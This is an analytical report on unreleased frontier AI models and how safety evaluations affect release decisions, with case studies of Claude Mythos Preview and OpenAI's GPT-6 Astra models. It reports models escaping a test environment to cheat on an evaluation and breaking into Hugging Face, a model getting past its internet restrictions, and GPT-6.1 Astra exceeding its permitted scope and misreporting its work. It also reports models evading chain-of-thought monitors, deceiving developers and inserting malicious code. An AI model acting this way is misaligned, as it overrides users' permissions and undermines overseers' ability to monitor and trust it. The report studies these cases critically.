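Even an exact spending figure would not reveal the number of models. Denain and Wu write that the rest of the money pays for things such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. The remaining $4.5 billion in OpenAI's 2024 budget could have paid for 45 runs at $100 million each or 45,000 runs at $100,000 each.

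A company's budget limits how many very large runs it could have hidden. If a run like GPT-4.5 costs $400 million, OpenAI could have afforded at most 11 more in 2024, and only by spending nothing on experiments or data, so the true number must be well below that. For runs costing $50 million, the limit is 90, which is too high to narrow the estimates of influence much.

### Why most trained models are never candidates for release

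Most trained models exist to answer a research question. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's approach as building a "hill-climbing machine", a process for repeatedly improving its models, which includes a framework for basing pretraining decisions on how results change with scale. In work of this kind, researchers commonly train small models of several sizes with and without a proposed change, and check whether the advantage holds as the models get larger. Comparing two designs at five sizes takes ten models. A company that tried 50 ideas this way would train 500 models, none of them meant for sale, before it started the run for its next product.

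A second group is teacher models, which companies use to train smaller models in a process called distillation. If the smaller model becomes nearly as good, the company may have little reason to sell the teacher, which costs more to run. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* discusses a possible case, Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had announced but did not release in 2024. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic finished the model, found that it performed well, and used it to generate training data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Sonnet's output, compared with $75 for the previous Opus model. But Bloomberg had reported that the release slipped and that large training runs disappointed several companies. Neither account, as Understanding AI relays them, involves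 a safety evaluation.

Checkpoints raise the count further. A run that saves one every six hours for three months leaves about 360 versions of the same model, and the company might develop one or two of them into products. Further training of the same base model adds more versions. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, explains that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, and that OpenAI keeps secret which models derive from which. Ten unreleased OpenAI models known to an outsider could therefore be ten separate projects or ten attempts to finish one.

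A raw count of unreleased models is therefore no evidence of whether evaluations have influence. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models in a year and releases five. If it abolished every safety evaluation, the number of unreleased models would hardly change. But those 995 models could include two cancelled products, and the decisions to cancel them could have been very important. The public financial figures do not separate cancelled products from research models.

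### What OpenAI disclosed about its base models

Companies seldom publish measurements of a model before they release it. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described how well the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict text, and proposed that all developers report the same measure.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A language model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

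L = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the same for the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would score 0. With natural logarithms, which are usual here, e^−L is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. OpenAI measures this on held-out data, which it keeps out of training so that the model cannot have memorised it. The data in this case are a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

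The next table sets out the values that Pachocki discussed, with the probabilities calculated from them.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
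| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot specify |

OpenAI thinks these seemingly small differences matter a great deal, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki also concedes that the company may not be testing for the abilities it expects between 0.68 and 0.70. That would make it hard to infer safety from clean results on dangerous capability evaluations, since these can hardly stop a model over an ability that nobody thought to test.

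OpenAI's chart includes a base model that the company had not released. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the chart that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He sees a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. That same month, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra to customers as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so someone who followed only the launches would have thought it was OpenAI's best model.

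This is useful evidence that the best released model can lag behind the best internal one, but it doesn't show that OpenAI decided to stop a model. A model that is unreleased in November may be due for release in January. OpenAI also did not disclose how many other base models it had trained and discarded, and pretraining scores don't show how a model did on safety evaluations.

Pachocki himself listed four other limits of the scores, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test and train their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as the ability to reason at length before answering. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, their scores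 will improve more slowly even if their abilities keep growing quickly.

Mowshowitz also raises a problem with tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older one than GPT-4o, and he relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text exactly as well as before will appear worse, because its prediction error per token will rise from 0.91 to 1.01. This could make the curve after GPT-4 look flatter than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data.

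For these reasons, the measure is more useful for comparing models within one family than for comparing companies. Microsoft's head of AI has said that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Hindustan Times found no equivalent figures from other developers. Competition is probably one reason for their absence. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he said the urgency of shared safety measures justified it.

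### How particular models become known

Outsiders usually learn of an unreleased model through a leak, an accident, the model's own research results or someone inside the company. Each of these is more likely to reveal some kinds of model than others, so the list of known unreleased models is not a representative sample.

**Leaks.** The magazine Fortune revealed the existence of Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files connected with its blog. The blog's software made uploaded files public unless a user changed the setting. Two security researchers found the material separately, and Anthropic closed off the store after Fortune contacted it. The company then confirmed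 that it was testing the model with early customers and called it the most capable it had built.

In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, and that its cybersecurity abilities warranted a cautious rollout, starting with organisations that could use it for defence. Outsiders therefore learned of both a commercial and a safety reason for limiting access before Anthropic had settled on a public explanation for withholding Mythos Preview from general release. But Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it does not record what the company's leaders said to each other.

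A leak of this kind is most likely to expose a model close to launch, because only such a model has an announcement, a name and customers. It can reveal a late decision to delay or restrict a release, but it will usually miss a run abandoned halfway or a model rejected before the marketing staff knew about it. Such projects leave traces in code and internal messages, which companies presumably guard better than blog drafts.

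**Incident inquiries.** In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn …* says OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Unreleased models were involved, and outsiders learned about them because the attack hit another company, which disclosed it before OpenAI spoke publicly.

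Inquiries like this can produce unusually detailed evidence, including what the company did afterwards. They tend to reveal pauses, rollbacks and new restrictions that follow visible harm. But they miss the decisions that would reflect best on evaluations. If a test reveals a dangerous tendency and the company stops the model in time, there is no incident to investigate. A sample of models known from incidents will therefore overrepresent failures of testing or containment. It will also contain almost no models that a company dropped because they were too expensive or not good enough.

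**Research results.** In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Companies have good reason to publicise such results, since a proof impresses other researchers and investors without giving anyone access to the model. Outside databases list some of these systems. Epoch AI, for example, labels Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" of May 2026 "Unreleased" in a table of models.

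Research results mostly reveal models that are very good at something people can check, and they seldom reveal a stop decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* describes an earlier example. An OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and researcher Jerry Tworek said in November 2025 that a much better version would appear in the coming months. He explained that public releases "have high requirements for level of polish", so the wait was partly about product quality. Research results miss mediocre models completely. They may also miss models whose most impressive abilities are dangerous, because a company would be foolish to demonstrate a new way of making a pathogen to prove that its model was strong.

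**Insiders.** On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some feared that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, including finding ways around safety restrictions. They also feared that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and that the most advanced internal ones give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

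The companies' replies contain the most specific information about their decisions. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost. Business Today reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. Outsiders would probably not learn of a delay like that from incidents, research papers or leaked marketing material, because the model did not yet exist.

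Insiders can thus expose decisions at any stage and may know the reasons for them, but outsiders cannot easily check what they say. As IBTimes UK notes, Axios did not name the employees who feared that executives would put profits first. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but they may have heard some of the same accounts from one another. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a journalist than people who think their company handled a model well. Insider reports therefore probably contain too many unresolved safety disputes and too few routine cancellations, although they sometimes reveal commercial or technical disappointments, as Bloomberg's reporting on the large runs of 2024 did.

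One might hope to combine the channels to estimate how many models they all miss. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that leaks reveal six unreleased models and insiders reveal five, with three models on both lists. Insiders have found half of the models known from leaks, so perhaps they find half of all models, which would put the total at

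6 × 5 / 3 = 10

This method works only if a model's appearance on one list doesn't make it more or less likely to appear on the other. That is a poor assumption for AI models. OpenAI's mathematics model became known through its manuscripts and then appeared in the Axios report, and any famous model will attract leaks, journalists and employees willing to talk. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low. Small experimental models and quietly abandoned runs may have almost no chance of appearing on any list, so the method would hardly count them.

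### Whether more models will stay internal

The gap between the models companies have and the models they sell could widen as models become useful for AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest gave more nuanced answers, such as that it would depend on the company. On the looser claim that advanced coding or research abilities would be *increasingly* reserved for companies or governments, 17 of the 25 agreed.

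The reasons they gave matter more here than the percentages. In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they said that computing power is limited and that a company might gain more by using it for its own research than by serving customers. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Security, or concern about abilities spreading, came up in only six interviews, and was partly a commercial concern because it included the fear that competitors would distil the model. But researchers in ten interviews also mentioned financial pressure to release, because companies that must keep raising money need to show growing revenue.

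The sample is small and probably not typical. About 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the team deliberately looked for researchers who had worked on or thought about AI that improves itself. They also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The participants' predictions of what companies would do are now more than a year old.

Still, if the half who expect internal use are right for the reasons they gave, the number of strong unreleased models will grow even if evaluations have no more influence than before. A company that built such a model for its own researchers might not consider it a cancelled release. One PhD student described a related possibility, in which a company trains a base model, never sells it, and distils it into the cheaper models that customers use. The public would then see regular launches without having heard of the model they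 were distilled from.

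## Models held back on stated safety grounds

Developers have sometimes held back a finished model and publicly cited safety as the reason. These cases are the most direct public evidence that test results can change a release, but most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. A company chooses which reason to give and usually withholds the results outsiders would need to check it. So for each case it helps to ask what the company tested, whether its safety framework required the decision, what became of the model, and what other motives the company might have had.

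### Cases before 2025

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about it and released a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It based this concern mainly on the quality of GPT-2's writing, not on a measurement of how much the model would help someone with bad intentions. AI companies did not yet have safety frameworks, so OpenAI was under no obligation to withhold the model, and it said it was not sure the decision was right.

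OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it collected evidence, much of which it published in a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI reasoned that the full model would add little to what people could already use, and it had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. Evaluations therefore helped to end a restriction on GPT-2 that OpenAI had imposed without them. The restriction also offered less protection by then, because two researchers at Brown University had published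 their own replication of the full model in August.

Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. The announcement got more press than a paper on language models normally would, but that doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model to get press. The story has also become simpler over time. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says that OpenAI did not release an early GPT model in 2019 because it was too dangerous, and then unveiled ChatGPT. It leaves out the full release in November 2019, so anyone relying on it would count a nine-month delay as a permanent stop.

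*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a different kind of case. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, saying it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its stated concern was how competitors would react to a strong product, not a bad test result, and that concern would have applied even if Claude had passed every safety test. Anthropic gave this account only around the time of the launch, so most outsiders learned of the delay after it was over. As a young company, Anthropic may also have needed time to turn a research model into a product, and outsiders cannot tell how much that contributed to the delay.

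In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a speech model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year, and a year later it had still not released the tool widely. The restriction covered only the imitation of voices that customers supply. OpenAI was already using the same model for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in a product for software developers, and it continued to sell those voices. The risk of impersonation was obvious from what the tool was built to do, so OpenAI hardly needed an evaluation to discover it.

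### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which it announced that it would not make the model generally available. It instead offered the model to a number of organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. This was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not making generally available, and it gives outsiders a long public record of tests on a withheld model, which is very unusual.

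Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview from general release because the model was too good at breaking into software. In the company's tests, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this ability to find flaws before attackers do, but general release would have given it to both at once. Anthropic hoped to give defenders a head start by first giving the model to the people who maintain the software.

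Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that the decision did not stem from the policy. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low overall. For new chemical and biological weapons, it thought this would hold even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty. It was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It reported the cybersecurity results in a separate part of the card.

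Someone who had read only the framework would have expected Anthropic to release the model. This is evidence that a dangerous capability evaluation can change a release decision even when no rule ties the decision to the result. But the lack of a rule makes the next decision harder to predict. Anthropic had not committed to withholding a model that reached a particular level of hacking ability, so it could later release an equally capable model without breaking a promise.

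Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially every measure it had, so a comparison with its earlier models' behavior alone would have given it little reason to hold the model back. But Anthropic also reported some problematic actions by early internal versions, and said the model's rare bad actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

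Anthropic also continued to use the model. Early signs of strong abilities had worried the company enough that it arranged its first 24-hour alignment review of a model before making it widely available to employees. An early version passed, and employees could use it from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The decision to hold the model back therefore applied to the general public but not to Anthropic's staff or chosen partners. This makes sense if the main danger was that attackers would get the model, but it would be a much weaker response to a model that might cause harm on its own.

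Cost is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the draft that Fortune found in March, Anthropic had acknowledged that the model was expensive to run, and the system card attributes the decision "largely" to cybersecurity, which leaves room for other reasons. A company short of computing power might limit a costly model to a few customers. But Anthropic could also have charged a high price, as it had done with earlier large models, and a shortage does not easily explain why it restricted what the partners could do with the model. Comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, is only moderately helpful. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 generally, and Mythos Preview was far better at cyberattacks but presumably also more expensive, so either explanation could account for the difference. The cybersecurity results seem to have mattered a good deal, and the cost may have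 made the decision easier.

In April, Anthropic wrote that it was developing a next generation of models for general access, along with safeguards for them. In June it published a joint system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and made Fable 5 generally available. In late September, ITPro still described Mythos as available only to approved organisations. The public therefore got Fable 5 instead of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. Whether this counts as a short delay depends on how much of Mythos Preview's ability customers could use in Fable 5. A company can release a model that is excellent at most tasks after a short delay and still restrict its dangerous abilities by blocking nearly all advanced cybersecurity requests.

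### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework, unlike Anthropic's, required a response. OpenAI paused some work on the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but said it would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That is plausible if "slowing" means slowing development, since Anthropic had already limited a release over the same kind of ability.

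Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

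One of the tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to write code that exploits a known vulnerability. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that solutions might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

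The threshold concerns unknown flaws, and benchmarks of known ones can't establish that a model meets it, so the work with human experts was probably more important. In that work, Astra found new vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack broke out of the browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI has not published these attacks, for good reason, so outsiders have to rely on its description of how hard they were.

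To meet the framework's requirements for a Critical model, OpenAI had to protect against people who would use Astra for attacks, and also against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had requested. It reported several improvements:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden cyber requests refused when the user tries to get around the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model went after surrounding security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

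The share of such requests that the model failed to refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by about four-fifths. OpenAI also has filters outside the model, which might catch some of the rest. OpenAI created the other test in response to the Hugging Face attack in July. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack and added tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model that was stuck would attack them. It ran the test without production safeguards, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% does not measure how often the model did such things for customers.

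OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began to launch Astra in stages on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was less than four weeks after the company first said that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI therefore delayed the release and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

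It is hard to say how long the delay was, because OpenAI wrote only that it had delayed parts of development and release over "several weeks" and did not say when Astra would have launched otherwise. The cybersecurity rating was only one cause. OpenAI had also paused some of Astra's training because of the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra had played no part, so some of the delay would have happened even if Astra had been much worse at hacking.

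The same problem applies to the safeguard improvements. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, so Astra would probably have been somewhat better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol even without the Critical rating. The rating changed what OpenAI had to show before it could go ahead. It probably also contributed to the extra work, but the difference between 59% and 91.5% does not measure how much.

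The Critical rating was also useful publicity, and OpenAI presented the launch two days later as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to make its product less convenient for paying customers. OpenAI could have wanted the publicity and also believed the rating.

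OpenAI also launched Astra with a known weakness in one of its safeguards, the automated monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts). In its safety overview for the launch, OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. OpenAI considered the risk limited because the ability seemed largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It judged that the other evidence outweighed a bad result, but a different company might have waited.

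On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested cyberattacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The model invented identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, although it also attacked targets that it described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it never attacked the tempting targets in OpenAI's own test. Both results can be true, since a model can behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, but AISI's findings suggest that OpenAI's tests before launch missed something important.

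### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the same day. The model was due in October, and OpenAI planned to build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release because of its own safety tests, and OpenAI confirmed this.

According to the Greek news site Reporter, which summarises the Journal's article, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. But it was worse on two kinds of alignment evaluation. One measured what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, or whether a model stays within what the user has permitted. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools and services when this might be unsafe. The other measured honesty about its work. Rai (2026),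 in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI described this as deceptive behaviour. The term can cover any misleading report, so it does not by itself mean that the model planned to deceive anyone.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it runs into difficulty, and calls the failure to do so "laziness". But an obstacle may be a deliberate restriction. Suppose an agent has to fix a program but is not allowed to change a file that other programs share. A lazy agent gives up too early, while an overly persistent one changes the file anyway. If it then reports only that the program works,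 the user will not know that it also changed the shared file. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

This account is plausible, but it comes with very little data. Jain's statement does not include a score, a pass mark or the number of tests, so outsiders know that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, but not by how much. The details in the press coverage all come from Jain, through the Journal's interview and the statement to other news organisations, so the many reports do not independently confirm the account. The AISI results from the same day concerned GPT-6 Astra, so they do not confirm OpenAI's findings on the newer model either.

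It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework required the cancellation. Jain spoke of OpenAI's "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models that it ships to users, but did not mention the framework. The framework's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, so a poor alignment result would not cross one, but it may matter indirectly. OpenAI had argued in *Path to Astra* that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity could cause serious harm on its own if it were misaligned, and so must meet a very high standard of alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra was a more capable version of a model at that level, so it was probably at that level too. If so, its alignment was one of the safeguards that the framework required, and the poor results could have made those safeguards inadequate.

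OpenAI said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but mentioned the extremely high bar only for users. The model may therefore have remained available to some employees after OpenAI decided not to release it to customers.

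### Other explanations for the cancellation

Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to attract investors and public interest. He concedes that exaggerated talk by AI executives has helped make their products seem powerful. But he argues that many people in the industry sincerely believe the work is dangerous. He also points to signs, which OpenAI would have noticed, that investors were reacting badly to news about model safety. Some users were also promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The timing makes a publicity motive less likely too, because OpenAI lost a product announcement one day before DevDay, its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new models.

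Political pressure is a more serious possibility. AFP reported that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI apologised for how it had handled an incident in which its agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The heads of several AI companies were about to meet President Trump, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently supported calls to slow development. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look careful and to avoid another incident involving a model it already knew was inclined to exceed its instructions. Without the test results, it would have had no particular reason to stop this model, but under less political pressure it might have made a different decision based on the same results.

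On 20 September, eight days earlier, a model in training had got past the restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI had responded by pausing work with its most capable models. OpenAI said that this model was not the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The incident may still have made managers more cautious.

Ordinary concern for quality could also explain the decision. Companies pay for an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra so that it can work for long periods without supervision. If it takes steps nobody approved and then reports them inaccurately, customers have to check everything and lose much of the benefit. A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might also delay such a model. Customers want honesty and obedience, whereas filters against weapons questions mostly make a product less convenient. The Astra case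 therefore shows that OpenAI will act on a poor alignment result when doing so at least partly serves its commercial interests. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if an unsafe model were a better product.

### What the failed tests imply about dangerous capability evaluations

GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment evaluations. OpenAI did not say that the model was too good at hacking or at designing weapons, and it had released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating in cybersecurity less than four weeks earlier. So the case should not count as a release that dangerous capability evaluations stopped.

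If OpenAI's account is broadly true, GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the common claim that safety evaluations never prevent a frontier release. Another common claim is narrower, that a dangerous capability evaluation has never led a developer to cancel a planned release, and GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence against it. Mythos Preview is the closest case to a counterexample, but Anthropic restricted the model to partners and had envisaged a cautious rollout before it announced the decision. Evidence against the broader claim can easily be mistaken for evidence against the narrower one.

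A poor alignment result may also be more likely than a worrying capability result to delay or end a planned release, even if the danger it reveals is smaller. OpenAI could respond to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability with filters and limited access, but these do little to stop a model from misreporting its work on ordinary tasks, and retraining takes time.

Capability evaluations could still have contributed indirectly. A model that exceeds its instructions is mainly a nuisance if it is weak, but might do great damage if it can break into well-protected systems. If Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to demand better behaviour from its successor, the capability evaluation helped to raise the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Checking this would require knowing whether OpenAI would have released a less capable model with the same alignment scores. Its release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had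 poor results, suggests that it might have. However, OpenAI created the test with the tempting targets only after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have known less about GPT-5.6 Sol at launch.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra adds

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) connects the two and describes the cancellation as a way to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, customers got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days later than planned, so for them the cancellation was much like a delay. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI similarly gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". It is not publicly clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses the base model that OpenAI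 kept, but OpenAI's stated plan and the short interval make this a reasonable guess.

It is hard to tell from the published highlights of the new model's test results whether OpenAI fixed what was wrong. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company evidently considered such behaviour important enough to examine separately.

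This closely resembles one of the two failings that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Both versions were worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting their work honestly to users, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released the other. The simplest explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse and that OpenAI had fixed most of the problem by November. Another is that OpenAI could tolerate more bad behaviour because it had better safeguards around the model. By then, it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned actions and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

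A less favourable explanation is that OpenAI lowered its standard. It was raising money, and Anthropic was days away from going public, so another cancellation would have been damaging. The published results don't establish this, but they can't rule it out either, because OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra in these highlights and has not given comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Scores for all three models on the same tests would let outsiders see whether the released model met a standard that the cancelled one missed.

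GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz therefore suspects that the models' similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but these differences do make equal scores weaker evidence that the models are equally safe.

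OpenAI also found that both new models were easier to jailbreak than before, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz writes that this only partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to speed up AI research. It kept the Critical rating in cybersecurity, so both Astra models that OpenAI released had that rating. OpenAI responded both times with safeguards and restricted access.

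The table below summarises the cases. In each case, the developer is the main source for the stated reason. The last column lists unproven motives that critics have alleged or that the circumstances suggest.

| Model | Evidence behind the decision | Did a safety framework require it? | Decision | What followed | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
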